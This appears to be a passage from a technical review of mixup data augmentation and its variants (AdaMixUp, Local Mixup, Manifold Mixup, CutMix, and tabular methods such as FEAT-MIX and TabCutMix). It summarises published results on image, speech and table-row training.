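Their remedy, AdaMixUp, adds two networks to the classifier. One looks at each pair and proposes a range for λ. The other learns to tell blends from real examples, and its loss steers the proposed ranges towards blends that don't pass for real ones. The classifier trains on the original examples as well as the blends. These are the test error rates in percent, where "20%" marks a dataset cut to a fifth of its training examples:

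| Dataset | Standard training | Mixup | AdaMixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.37 | 6.92 | 6.21 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.50 | 3.80 | 3.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.53 | 4.24 | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.60 | 21.14 | 20.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 7.68 | 7.88 | 6.85 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 28.47 | 29.39 | 26.72 |
| ImageNet, small crops | 53.00 | 54.89 | 49.17 |

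Mixup with its default α did worse than standard training on four of the eight datasets. Guo and colleagues suspect that collisions caused this, but they didn't count them. Chidambaram and colleagues cut their datasets to 20% of their size to match these experiments and found no close collisions. They dispute that conflicts with real examples explain the losses at high α. I expect collisions to be more likely for digits, which are simple strokes on an empty background, than for colour photographs.

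The ranges that AdaMixUp learned were at most 0.035 wide, and on seven of the eight datasets they began between 0.48 and 0.52, so the method settled on blends close to half and half. Those blends are the most harmful on the three-point line, but in images they are probably the easiest to recognise as artificial.

It is less clear how much of AdaMixUp's gain comes from avoiding collisions. Removing the network that detects blends raised the error from 3.52% to 3.83% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.97% to 24.75% on CIFAR-100, so this network matters within the method. But plain mixup had an error of only 21.14% on CIFAR-100, and unlike AdaMixUp it doesn't train on the original examples as well as the blends. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) reports that Manifold Mixup, which blends a network's internal representations and needs no extra networks, matches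 or outperforms AdaMixUp.

The quadratic example suggests a simpler remedy, which is to give distant pairs less weight. Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022) do this with Local Mixup, introduced in *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality*, which multiplies the loss on each blend by a weight that falls with the distance between its parents. They first tested a version with a hard distance limit on two coiled spirals in the plane, one per class, where a segment between distant points of one spiral often crosses the other. Averaged over 1,000 runs, mixup still beat standard training, and Local Mixup beat both. The best limit excluded more than three quarters of all pairs.

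On images the gains were small. Local Mixup reduced the error from mixup's 4.13% to 4.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 8.31% to 8.20% on SVHN. On Fashion-MNIST, standard training had an error of 6.20%, mixup 6.36% and Local Mixup 5.97%. Baena and colleagues used test error to choose the strength of the weighting, which favours their method, so differences of 0.1 points are weak evidence. Hard distance limits did no better than mixup on these datasets, which suggests that blends of distant images are useful even if some are misleading. The dataset alone doesn't seem to explain mixup's slight loss on Fashion-MNIST, since Guo and colleagues saw a gain there with a different network.

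Baena and colleagues note that explicit contradictions do not necessarily arise in high dimensions. For a small table, one can test for them by generating a few thousand blends, finding the nearest real row to each, and examining the blends that lie as close to a real row as real rows lie to each other. If many of these have labels that disagree with their neighbours' labels, restricting or down-weighting distant pairs is worth trying. The distances are meaningful only if the columns are on comparable scales.

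### Training for too long

Misleading labels may also cause harm that appears only after long training. *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained networks for far longer than usual and found that test error under mixup first fell and then rose.

| Data | Other augmentation | Longest training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all and 30% | none | 1,600 epochs |
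| CIFAR-100, all | none | 1,600 epochs |
| SVHN, all and 30% | none | 1,000 epochs |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 10% | crops and flips | 7,000 epochs |

On the full CIFAR-10, a residual network's test error began to rise after about 200 epochs of mixup but kept falling under standard training. Mixup still had the lower error until about epoch 400. The turning point came earlier with less data and much later with crops and flips. On the full SVHN dataset, long standard training also reduced accuracy, so the decline there isn't specific to mixup.

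Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to label noise. Let f_j(x) be the true probability of class j at input x. If one draws a single class at random from a blend's soft label, the probability that it differs from the true class is at least

½ · max over j of |f_j(x̃) − [λ·f_j(x) + (1−λ)·f_j(x′)]|

where x and x′ are the parents. This is zero only where the true probabilities change linearly between them. (The paper takes the most probable class instead of a random draw, and the bound can then fail. If the truth is (1, 0) and the soft label is (0.7, 0.3), the most probable class is correct, yet the bound is 0.15.) The worst case is a blend whose true class is neither parent's, as with the 8 made from a 1 and a 5.

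To explain why the harm comes late, they analyse least-squares regression on fixed features, trained by gradient descent. Their bound on the error has two parts for each direction in the space of weights:

A·e^(−2s) + B·(1 − e^(−s))²

Here s is training time multiplied by the learning rate and by a constant for that direction. A reflects the initial distance from the correct weights, and B reflects the effect of the noisy labels. With A = 1 and B = 0.25, the sum falls from 1 to 0.2 at s ≈ 1.6 and then rises to 0.25. Training first moves the weights towards the real pattern and later towards the errors in the labels.

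A U-shaped upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself is U-shaped, but a small experiment supports the account. Liu and colleagues generated 20 examples with 10 input columns from a random "teacher" network and trained a second network on them. Test loss fell and then rose under mixup, while it levelled off under standard training, although mixup still did better overall. Fixing λ at 0.5, where the label errors are largest, made the loss start rising earlier.

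The label-noise explanation is strongest for regression of this kind, because the teacher defines a correct target for every blend. For photographs, it assumes that every overlay of two images has a true class, which Guo and colleagues reject in their framework. Inexact labels also seem to be tolerable at ordinary training lengths, since Zou, Cao and colleagues still saw clear gains on CIFAR-10 with deliberately mismatched label weights. The U-shaped curve is therefore well supported on these image datasets, but label noise is a plausible but unproven cause.

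The practical remedy is to switch from mixup to standard training partway through. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a well-timed switch prevented the decline. Switching too early lost some of mixup's benefit, and switching too late did not undo the damage. After the switch, the gradient quickly fell to almost zero, which indicates that the network already fitted the original examples. Zou, Cao and colleagues' analysis of rare features led to the same advice.

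Keeping the original examples in the loss throughout training is less effective. Liu and colleagues tried this with RegMixup, which adds a weighted mixup loss to the ordinary one. With a weight of 0.1, the decline still occurred but started later. With a weight of 2, the results were nearly the same as with plain mixup.

One can time the switch by tracking accuracy on unmixed validation data and saving the model at regular intervals. This matters most for small datasets, where the turning point comes early. The choice of validation data matters too. Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newly collected test sets for the same classes. Accuracy on both fell with longer mixup training, as it had on the original test set, but accuracy on images with heavy artificial noise kept improving.

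## Controlled experiments on images and speech

Most of the early evidence for mixup comes from paired experiments, in which researchers train the same network twice, once on the original examples and once on blends of them, and compare the errors on new data.

### ImageNet and CIFAR

ImageNet's usual training set has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and its validation set has 50,000. In the 2017 mixup paper, Zhang and colleagues trained several residual networks on ImageNet, first with only ordinary crops and flips, then with mixup added at α = 0.2 or 0.4. The error is the percentage of validation images for which the network's top prediction is wrong. The number in a network's name is its number of layers.

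| Network | Epochs | Standard training | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 23.5 | 23.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 90 | 22.1 | 21.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 90 | 21.2 | 20.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 23.6 | 22.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 200 | 22.0 | 20.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 200 | 21.3 | 20.1 |

At 90 epochs, mixup's gain for ResNet-50 is about 100 images out of 50,000 (0.2 points), and the baseline figure comes from another group's paper, so the gain could easily be noise. Training for 200 epochs did not improve the standard networks, but the mixup networks kept improving, and the gap for ResNet-50 grew to 1.5 points. This is probably because mixup makes new blends in every epoch, so longer training gives the network more new examples. Each setting has only one reported figure, with no spread over repeated runs, though mixup did better in every comparison.

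Values of α between 0.1 and 0.4 helped on ImageNet, and large values made the networks underfit. Stronger mixing helped on CIFAR, where mixup with α = 1 reduced the error of an 18-layer residual network from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. The error of DenseNet, a much larger network, fell from 19.0% to 16.8% on CIFAR-100. The smallest network gained the most on CIFAR, whereas the larger networks had gained the most on ImageNet at 90 epochs.

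### Speech, and a network too small to benefit

For speech, Zhang and colleagues used 65,000 one-second recordings of 30 command words. They turned each recording into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, and averaged the grids. They trained on the original examples for the first five of the 30 epochs because this sped up early learning.

Mixup reduced the test error of VGG-11, the larger network, from 4.6% to 3.8% at α = 0.1 and 3.4% at α = 0.2. It raised the error of LeNet, a small older design, from 10.3% to 10.8% and 11.3% respectively. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that mixup outperforms standard training on this task therefore holds only for VGG-11. LeNet probably had too little capacity to fit the original examples well, and regularisation doesn't help a model that already underfits.

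### Training on wrong labels

A high-capacity network can memorise incorrect labels. To test whether mixup prevents this, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, left the test labels intact and trained the 18-layer network for 200 epochs. The table gives the lowest test error and the test error at the end of training, both in percent.

| Labels replaced | Standard: lowest | Standard: final | Mixup: lowest | Mixup: final |
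|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.7 | 16.6 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 18.8 | 44.6 | 11.3 | 12.7 |
| 80% | 36.5 | 73.9 | 25.3 | 30.9 |

With 80% random labels, the final errors of mixup and standard training differ by 43 percentage points. Much of that gap arises because standard training gets worse late in the run. Stopping each network when its error is lowest reduces the gap to 11 points, which is still large, but knowing when to stop requires some clean validation labels.

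The standard network's final training error on the random labels was only 0.8%, so it had memorised nearly all of them. The mixup network's error was 85%. A network that ignored the random labels would have an error of 90% if they were spread evenly over ten classes. To memorise a wrong label under mixup, a network has to reproduce it in blends with constantly changing examples.

These results needed strong mixing, with α = 8 or 32. Zhang and colleagues report the best of four values. At the 80% level, dropout, which switches off random units during training, reached a final error of 35.1% alone and 24.8% with mixup.

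### Adversarial attacks

The 2017 experiments fit the mathematical analysis above, which predicts that mixup protects only against small attacks. Zhang and colleagues attacked ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, changing each pixel by at most 4 units. A white-box attacker computes the changes using the gradients of the network under attack, while a black-box attacker computes them on a different network and hopes they also work on the target.

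| Attack | Standard training: error | Mixup: error |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, one step | 90.7 | 75.2 |
| White-box, ten steps | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Black-box, one step | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Black-box, ten steps | 57.3 | 40.9 |

An attacker who knows the network and takes ten steps succeeds almost every time. Under this attack, the mixup network's top-five error (how often the right class is missing from its five highest-ranked answers) was 95.8%, slightly worse than the 93.4% for the network trained without mixup. Mixup makes crude attacks and attacks designed on another network less effective, but it doesn't protect against a determined attacker.

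### What carries the effect

An ablation changes one part of a method at a time to see which parts matter. Zhang and colleagues ran one on CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network, at two strengths of weight decay. Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step and is the most common regulariser. These are the main rows, with test error in percent:

| Training method | Weak weight decay (0.0001) | Strong weight decay (0.0005) |
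|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.53 | 5.18 |
| Mixup: random pairs, mixed labels | 4.24 | 4.68 |
| Mixed labels, partner from the 200 nearest neighbours | 4.98 | 5.26 |
| Random pairs, label of the nearer parent | 5.17 | 5.72 |
| Random pairs within a class | 5.23 | 5.55 |
| Neighbours within a class (SMOTE-style) | 5.45 | 5.52 |
| Label smoothing only, ε = 0.05 | 5.25 | 5.02 |
| Random pairs, inputs mixed, label smoothing with ε = 0.2 | 4.98 | 5.06 |
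| Gaussian noise only, σ = 0.05 | 5.53 | 5.04 |

The error rate rises from 4.24% to 5.17% if each blend gets only the label of its nearer parent instead of a mixed label. Label smoothing makes the targets soft again but recovers little of the lost accuracy. Mixed labels seem to help because they give weight to the other parent's class, instead of spreading it over all ten classes. The mismatched label weights that Zou, Cao and colleagues tried also did this, which may be why they still worked.

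Mixup also benefits from pairing distant examples. Mixing each example only with its 200 nearest neighbours loses more than half of the gain, and SMOTE-style mixing loses nearly all of it. This shows that most of the benefit here comes from filling in the space between classes, and little from filling in the space around each class. It isn't a fair test of SMOTE, which was designed for rare classes, because CIFAR-10 has none.

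In the two weight-decay columns, standard training does better with strong weight decay and mixup does better with weak, because mixup already regularises the model and strong weight decay adds too much. A fair comparison therefore uses each method's better setting. Mixup's lead over standard training is then 0.94 points (4.24% against 5.18%) instead of 1.29, and SMOTE-style mixing, which is slightly ahead of standard training in the first column, falls behind it.

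The main CIFAR results above used weak weight decay for both methods, so they probably overstate mixup's gain somewhat. Small differences in the table are weak evidence, since 0.1 points is ten test images.

### Manifold Mixup: averaging inside the network

The same ablation also tried mixing a network's hidden values in place of its inputs. Mixing at an early layer worked nearly as well as ordinary mixup, but mixing before the fourth block of layers gave an error of 5.95% at weak weight decay, worse than no mixing at all. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, got better results by changing the layer from batch to batch. Each training step goes like this:

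1. Pick a layer at random from a chosen set, which may include the input.
2. Run the examples through the network up to that layer.
3. Average the hidden values of each pair, and the labels, with the same λ.
4. Run the blends through the remaining layers and update the whole network, including the layers below the blend.

The last step lets the network resolve conflicts between mixed labels. Suppose two line segments, each joining an example of class A to one of class B, cross at a point. One segment may label that point 50% A and the other 5% A. Ordinary mixup can't move the inputs, so the conflict remains, but a network that mixes hidden values can learn to rearrange them until the conflict disappears.

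Verma and colleagues prove that, for d classes, a hidden layer with d−1 dimensions is enough to remove all such conflicts. The proof assumes a network that can represent any function and a loss that is zero when the prediction equals the target. In a wider layer, each class can then vary only in directions that don't affect the output. With 12 dimensions and 10 classes, there are 3 such directions.

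They checked this flattening on MNIST by measuring how far each class spreads in every direction except its widest. The total was 78.7 under standard training, 66.9 under mixup and 41.0 under Manifold Mixup.

The 18-layer network's error on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs of 1,200 epochs, was 4.83% with standard training, 3.82% with mixup and 2.95% with Manifold Mixup. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 24.01%, 22.11% and 20.34%. Accuracy also depended on which layers were mixed. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, choosing among the input and the first two hidden positions gave 97.23% accuracy, compared with 96.73% for the input alone and 95.19% for the second hidden position alone, which was no better than standard training. Like ordinary mixup, Manifold Mixup helped against one-step adversarial attacks but not significantly against stronger attacks with many steps.

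### CutMix: pasting instead of averaging

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) argue in *CutMix* that blending two photographs produces unnatural and locally ambiguous images. Their method instead replaces a rectangle in one image with the corresponding rectangle from another. The rectangle's sides are √(1−λ) times those of the image, so it covers a share 1−λ of the area, and each image's label is weighted by the share of the area that image occupies. With λ = 0.75 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the patch measures 112 by 112 pixels and the label of its source image gets a weight of 25%.

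Each pixel now comes from only one photograph, so textures and edges stay realistic except at the border of the patch. The label can still be misleading, because a patch of empty sky from a picture of a bird adds as much weight to the "bird" label as a patch of the same size that shows the bird.

Yun and colleagues compared the methods on classification, localisation and detection. They scored classification by error, where lower is better, and the other two by measures where higher is better. In localisation, a network trained only on class labels marks where an object is. For detection, they fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to find all objects in a scene.

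| Task | Standard | Mixup | Manifold Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet error, ResNet-50 | 23.68 | 22.58 | 22.50 | 21.40 |
| CIFAR-100 error, PyramidNet-200 | 16.45 | 15.63 | 16.14 | 14.47 |
| CIFAR-10 error, PyramidNet-200 | 3.85 | 3.09 | 3.15 | 2.88 |
| ImageNet localisation | 46.30 | 45.84 | not tested | 47.25 |
| Pascal VOC detection, Faster R-CNN | 75.6 | 73.9 | not tested | 76.7 |

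Mixup improved classification but made localisation and detection slightly worse, whereas CutMix improved all three. Manifold Mixup clearly beat mixup in its own paper, but in these experiments it was barely ahead on ImageNet and behind on CIFAR. The classification figures are the best each network reached during training, so they slightly overstate every method's performance.

Yun and colleagues also varied the labels on CIFAR-100. Splitting the label equally between the two images, regardless of area, raised the error from 14.47% to 15.17%, and using only the label of the larger part raised it to 15.89%. As in the mixup ablation, including both classes in the label mattered more than weighting them precisely.

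### Why images suit averaging

All pixels share a unit and a scale, so the average of two brightness values is another brightness value, and a person can often name both objects in a double exposure. Spectrograms share this property, since every cell measures the strength of a sound. Distance measurements by Chidambaram and colleagues also showed that blends of photographs are rarely close to a real image of a third class.

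The networks are also large for the amount of data. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters, or about 20 for each ImageNet training image, and PyramidNet-200 has more than 500 for each of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-100's training set. Such networks can memorise random labels, so, unlike LeNet, they have capacity to spare when a regulariser makes the task harder.

### Mixup and CutMix in 2025 and 2026

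Mixup and CutMix are still common in training recipes. *ViT-5* (2026) updates the vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. It uses mixup with α = 0.8 and CutMix with α = 1 during 400 to 800 epochs of training on ImageNet and during the fine-tuning that follows. *An interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification* (2026) applies both methods to MRI scans. These uses are not evidence that mixing helps, since researchers can reuse a recipe without testing its parts.

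A matched comparison by Bassam, Garbers and colleagues (2026), in *TreemapMix*, is more informative. They trained four compact vision transformers on ImageNet for 110 epochs, three times each, always with the usual single-image changes (crops, flips, colour shifts). The table gives accuracy in percent, from the smallest network to the largest.

| Network | No mixing | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
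| ViT-Wee | 77.94 | 76.22 | 76.13 |
| ViT-Little | 79.43 | 78.64 | 79.12 |
| ViT-Medium | 79.80 | 79.80 | 80.23 |
| ViT-Betwixt | 80.28 | 80.84 | 81.23 |

Mixing lowered the smallest network's accuracy by almost two points but raised the largest network's. Longer training made the effect of mixing more favorable, as it had in 2017. For ViT-Little, using mixup and CutMix together lowered accuracy by 0.6 points at 110 epochs but raised it by 0.6 at 320. For ViT-Wee, the drop in accuracy shrank from 1.7 points to 0.6. On CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images, mixup raised the accuracy of all four networks by 1.5 to 1.9 points.

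Mixing did not replace ordinary single-image augmentation, without which ViT-Betwixt reached only 77.18% accuracy on ImageNet even with both mixing methods. Mixup widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy on all four networks, for example from 5.2 to 7.7 points on ViT-Betwixt.

CutMix tends to beat mixup on current networks. In *MergeMix* (2025), which trained models of several sizes on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, CutMix led by 1.0 to 6.5 points. *Configuring Data Augmentations to Reduce Variance Shift in Positional Embedding* (2024) reports that CutMix clearly helped a vision transformer on ImageNet and that adding mixup on top lowered accuracy. The proposed cause is that averaging two unrelated images in equal parts halves the variance of each pixel, so the network trains on images with less contrast than those it later receives. CutMix pastes part of one image into another,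 which doesn't reduce the variance. In Bassam and colleagues' runs, adding mixup to CutMix made little difference on ImageNet but helped on CIFAR-100.

### Does large-scale pretraining make mixing unnecessary?

More data and more augmentation are partly substitutes. Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, trained vision transformers on ImageNet and on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger. Models trained on ImageNet with well-chosen augmentation and regularisation matched models trained on ImageNet-21k without them.

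On the larger set, with the same total computation, almost any augmentation or regularisation hurt all but the largest models. When training ran ten times longer, these methods helped more of the models but still hurt the smaller ones. Every setting with mixup also included random distortions of single images, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from mixup.

Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence. *MLP-Mixer* (2021) reports no consistent improvement from mixup when fine-tuning models pretrained on JFT-300M, a private Google dataset of about 300 million images. *CLIP Itself is a Strong Fine-tuner* (2022) fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the internet, on ImageNet. In its 50-epoch tests, accuracy was highest without mixup or CutMix. The paper's explanation is that blended images look nothing like the pretraining data, so they force the model to change more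 than it needs to.

These results are several years old and cover only a few model families, but they agree with Bassam and colleagues' experiments, where mixing helped most when data were scarce. Someone fine-tuning a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of images should probably start without mixup and add it only if validation accuracy improves. For a large network trained from scratch on a modest dataset, mixup or CutMix is still a good default if the training run is long enough.

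## Why table rows are harder to mix, and the versions designed for them

Suppose mixup blends two flow records with λ = 0.7:

| Column | Flow A | Flow B | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | TCP | UDP | 70% TCP, 30% UDP |
| Packets | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Bytes | 400 | 9,000 | 2,980 |
| Mean packet size | 100 | 900 | 340 |

No real connection could produce this blend. A flow can't contain 5.8 packets or be 70% TCP. The columns are also inconsistent, because 2,980 bytes in 5.8 packets is about 514 bytes per packet, but the mean-size column holds 340.

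Networks can learn from blends of two photographs even though the blended images are impossible, so an impossible table row is not necessarily harmful. A blended row does harm if it lies close to real rows with a different label, or if it pushes the model towards a smoother rule than the data support. Several common properties of tables make such harm more likely.

### Categories, computed columns and skewed scales

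Two categories have no midpoint, and how much this matters depends on the encoding. If each protocol has its own yes/no column, a blend of 70% TCP and 30% UDP has 0.7 in the TCP column and 0.3 in the UDP column, values that no real row has. The problem is worse if a single column stores the protocol number. TCP is 6 and UDP is 17, so the same blend gives 9.3, and 9 is the number of an unrelated routing protocol. SMOTE has the same weakness. According to *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (2025), applying it directly to a table with both numbers and categories can produce nonsensical combinations.

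*TabPrep* (2026), a paper on feature engineering, argues that raw categories have no meaningful smoothness or similarity. They may instead mark groups of rows where the target follows different rules. For example, a flow of 50 packets might be ordinary over TCP but suspicious over UDP. Mixup can discourage the model from learning separate rules for the two protocols, because it penalises steep changes in the model's score along the line between a TCP row and a UDP row.

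The mean packet size goes wrong because it is a ratio. Suppose two flows have p₁ and p₂ packets with mean sizes m₁ and m₂. Dividing the blended bytes by the blended packets then gives a result that differs from the blended mean-size column by

λ(1−λ)·(p₁ − p₂)·(m₁ − m₂) / (λ·p₁ + (1−λ)·p₂)

For flows A and B, this is 0.21 · 4,800 / 5.8 ≈ 174, the difference between 514 and 340. For λ strictly between 0 and 1, the gap disappears only if both flows have the same number of packets or the same mean size. Blending does preserve sums, so if outgoing and incoming packets add up to the total in both rows, they also add up in the blend.

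One remedy is to blend the packets and bytes and then recompute the mean size, but this requires someone to know the formula behind every computed column. Another is to take logarithms before mixing, which turns a ratio into a difference that averaging preserves. After converting back, the blend of A and B has 5.27 packets, 1,018 bytes and a mean size of 193, which is still the bytes divided by the packets. But a column that is the sum of other columns no longer equals their sum after this kind of mixing.

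Logarithms also help with skewed columns. Most flows are small and a few are enormous. If a 400-byte flow with 90% of the weight is mixed with a one-gigabyte download, the blend has about 100 million bytes. It resembles a large download, but 90% of its label comes from the small flow. Standardising the column to mean 0 and variance 1 makes no difference, because the result is the same whether the values are rescaled before or after averaging. Mixing the logarithms instead gives a blend of about 1,700 bytes. Researchers often use a quantile transformation instead of logarithms, which replaces each value with its rank and can spread the ranks along a bell curve. This reduces the skew but generally doesn't preserve sums or ratios.

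### Uninformative columns and targets that jump

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared neural networks with models built from decision trees on 45 datasets. The tree-based models did better in the main comparison, which used at most 10,000 training rows per dataset. Removing the categorical columns narrowed the gap but left most of it, so better handling of categories would solve only part of the problem.

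Grinsztajn and colleagues looked for the other causes by altering the tables and measuring how the gap changed. None of these experiments used mixup, but they show what a method for tables has to handle.

Many columns contributed almost nothing. Removing the less important half barely changed the accuracy of a tree model. A model trained only on the removed columns did poorly, which suggests that most of them were uninformative rather than duplicates of others. Adding columns of random noise lowered accuracy more for simple networks than for trees.

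Their explanation is that a simple network treats all directions in the input space alike. Rotating the data, so that every new column is a combination of the old ones, doesn't change how well the network learns. It therefore has to learn from examples which directions matter. A tree splits on one column at a time and benefits when each column has a separate meaning. After random rotations, the trees fell behind the networks.

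Mixup doesn't bias a network toward the original columns, because blending two rows and then rotating the result gives the same point as rotating both rows and then blending them.

The targets also tended to jump instead of changing gradually. Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the training labels by averaging them over nearby rows. Even slight smoothing clearly lowered the trees' accuracy but barely affected the networks, which suggests that the networks had not learned the jumps.

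Mixup may reinforce this tendency, because its labels change gradually along the line between two rows. *ExcelFormer* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a therapy that is unsuitable for a 10-year-old and a 70-year-old but would benefit a 40-year-old. Mixing the 10-year-old and the 70-year-old equally produces a 40-year-old labelled "unsuitable". This conflict arises when one class lies between two parts of another, and it can occur in more places in a table whose targets jump often.

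Abrupt jumps in the target are a reason for caution with mixup, but they don't rule it out. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that their results are compatible with reports that regularisation helps networks on tables, since the right regularisation may let a network learn irregular patterns.

### Why decision trees gain little from soft labels

Decision trees do so well on tables that it seems natural to train them on blended rows. Many decision-tree programs accept only one class per row, but a blend labelled 70% A and 30% B can be entered twice, once as A with weight 0.7 and once as B with weight 0.3. A tree counts the weighted classes in each of its final groups, called leaves, so the two copies have the same effect as one soft label.

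The deeper reason is that trees lack the faults that soft labels correct in networks. A leaf with seven rows of class A and three of class B already predicts a 70% probability of class A. A random forest averages many trees, which softens its predictions further. A tree's prediction is also constant between thresholds, so it has no slope for mixup to reduce.

A decision tree predicts a constant value in each leaf, so it can only fit gradually changing blended labels in steps. Suppose every real row below 10 in some column belongs to class A and every row above 10 to class B. One split is enough for the real data. But a blend of rows at 0 and 20 that lands on 9 is labeled 45% B, although every real row there is A. The tree may then use further splits to fit the gradual change in labels between real rows. If the number of splits is limited, this leaves fewer for separating real rows.

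Soft labels can still be useful for some tree-based models. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Deep Forest with Learnable Layerwise Augmentation Policy Schedules*, trained a deep forest, which stacks forests in layers. Each layer passes its predicted class probabilities to the next as extra columns, so an overconfident layer can mislead all the later ones. Regularisation therefore has more room to help than in a single forest.

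Zhu and colleagues replaced the random forests with a form of gradient boosting that supports soft labels, and they mixed rows by swapping columns. They also tuned the share of mixed rows and the value of α separately for each layer. The complete system was more accurate than an ordinary deep forest, but it also averaged the predictions of all layers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the mixed rows alone.

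### Mixing after the network has processed the columns

Hidden-layer mixup avoids blending raw categories. A network for tables usually first turns the value in each column into an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training. For a protocol column, it looks up one list for TCP and another for UDP. For a numeric column, it often multiplies the value by one learned list and adds another.

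Blending immediately after this step usually changes nothing. For a numeric column with value x, learned lists w and b, and a partner value x′, we get

λ·(x·w + b) + (1−λ)·(x′·w + b) = (λ·x + (1−λ)·x′)·w + b

which is the embedding of the blended value. Likewise, averaging the lists for TCP and UDP gives the same result as feeding in 0.7 for TCP and 0.3 for UDP. *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations* (2024) points out that hidden-layer mixup is ordinary mixup when applied at the input layer. With linear embeddings, the same is true one step later. The methods differ only once the network has applied a non-linear step.

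Onishi and Megro (2023), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Tabular Data in Deep Learning*, mix rows near the end of the network. They use a tabular transformer, which repeatedly relates the columns' embeddings to one another and collects the result in a summary vector. They run two real rows through the whole transformer, average the two summary vectors using a weight λ, and predict from the result. As in Manifold Mixup, they mix the labels with the same λ, and training also updates the layers before the mixing step.

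The transformer processes only real rows, so it never receives a fractional protocol or an inconsistent mean packet size. It can also avoid the problem in the therapy example by placing the 40-year-old's summary somewhere other than between those of the other two patients.

This approach does little about uninformative columns, which can still influence the summary. The user must also choose where to mix. Mixing late directly regularises only the final prediction step, while mixing early may be almost the same as ordinary mixup. The best mixing strength is also hard to guess, and the selected α ranged from 0.1 to 2 across the 13 datasets that Onishi and Megro used.

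### Swapping columns and weighting the label

CutMix carries over to tables if columns take the place of patches. Every value in the new row then comes from a real row, so no category is fractional and no byte count lies between two others. For a table with d columns, the steps are:

1. Draw λ from Beta(α, α).
2. Choose λ·d columns at random, rounded down, and keep their values from row A.
3. Fill the other columns with the values from row B.
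4. Give A's label a weight of c and B's label a weight of 1−c.

Onishi and Megro use the simplest choice for c, which is the share of columns that come from A. It has to be the actual share after rounding. With three columns and λ = 0.6, only one column comes from A, so c is 1/3.

Counting columns treats an informative column and a useless one as equals. Zhu and colleagues instead weight each column by its importance:

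c = (sum of the importance of the columns kept from A) / (sum of the importance of all columns)

Take three columns of the flow records, with made-up importances of 0.1 for protocol, 0.3 for packets and 0.6 for bytes. If the new row keeps the protocol and packets of flow A and takes the bytes of flow B, it is (TCP, 4, 9,000). Its label weight for A is

c = (0.1 + 0.3) / (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6) = 0.4

Counting columns would have given A two thirds of the label, even though the most informative column comes from B.

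FEAT-MIX, which Chen and colleagues designed for their network ExcelFormer, uses the same formula but measures a column's importance by mutual information, which is how much knowing the column reduces the uncertainty about the target. This can be calculated from the training table without training a model first, whereas Zhu and colleagues take the importance from the trees in the preceding layer of their deep forest.

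To test the weighting, Chen and colleagues added columns of random noise to six small datasets. On the three classification datasets, FEAT-MIX lost less performance than CutMix, though on one the difference was only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one regression dataset, FEAT-MIX did better with the noise than without it. Noise columns contain no information about the target, so this gain suggests that chance variation is large enough to matter in such a small test.

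Importance weighting has several limits. Mutual information scores each column separately, so two columns that predict the label only in combination both score zero. If several columns contain the same information, as bytes and mean packet size partly do, the sum counts it more than once. The weights also depend on the training data. If all attacks in a table come from one machine, the source address gets a very high weight and largely determines the label of every blend, even though it predicts nothing on another network.

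Swapping can also create rows that contradict the data. Suppose harmless traffic uses either TCP with port 443 or UDP with port 53, and an attack uses TCP with port 53. Swapping the ports between one harmless row of each kind produces an exact copy of the attack, labelled "harmless". Ordinary mixup of the same two rows would give a fractional value for the protocol, which can't match a real row.

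### Keeping related columns together

Swapping also causes problems with computed columns. The row (TCP, 4, 9,000) has 2,250 bytes per packet, above the usual Ethernet limit of 1,500. If it also kept flow A's mean packet size of 100, the mismatch between the stated mean and the actual bytes per packet would be larger than in the averaged row.

*Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this by moving related columns as a group. Its basic method, TabCutMix, picks two rows of the same class and draws λ uniformly between 0 and 1. It takes each column from the first row with probability λ and from the second row otherwise. The new row keeps their shared label.

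Under this rule, three given columns, such as packets, bytes and mean packet size, all come from the same row with probability λ³ + (1−λ)³, which averages one half. In the other half of the blends, one of the three comes from a different row than the other two.

The improved version, TabCutMixPlus, adds these steps:

1. Measure how strongly each pair of columns is associated, with a measure suited to their types. For two numeric columns this is the ordinary correlation.
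2. Group strongly associated columns by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar columns or groups.
3. Swap each group as a unit.

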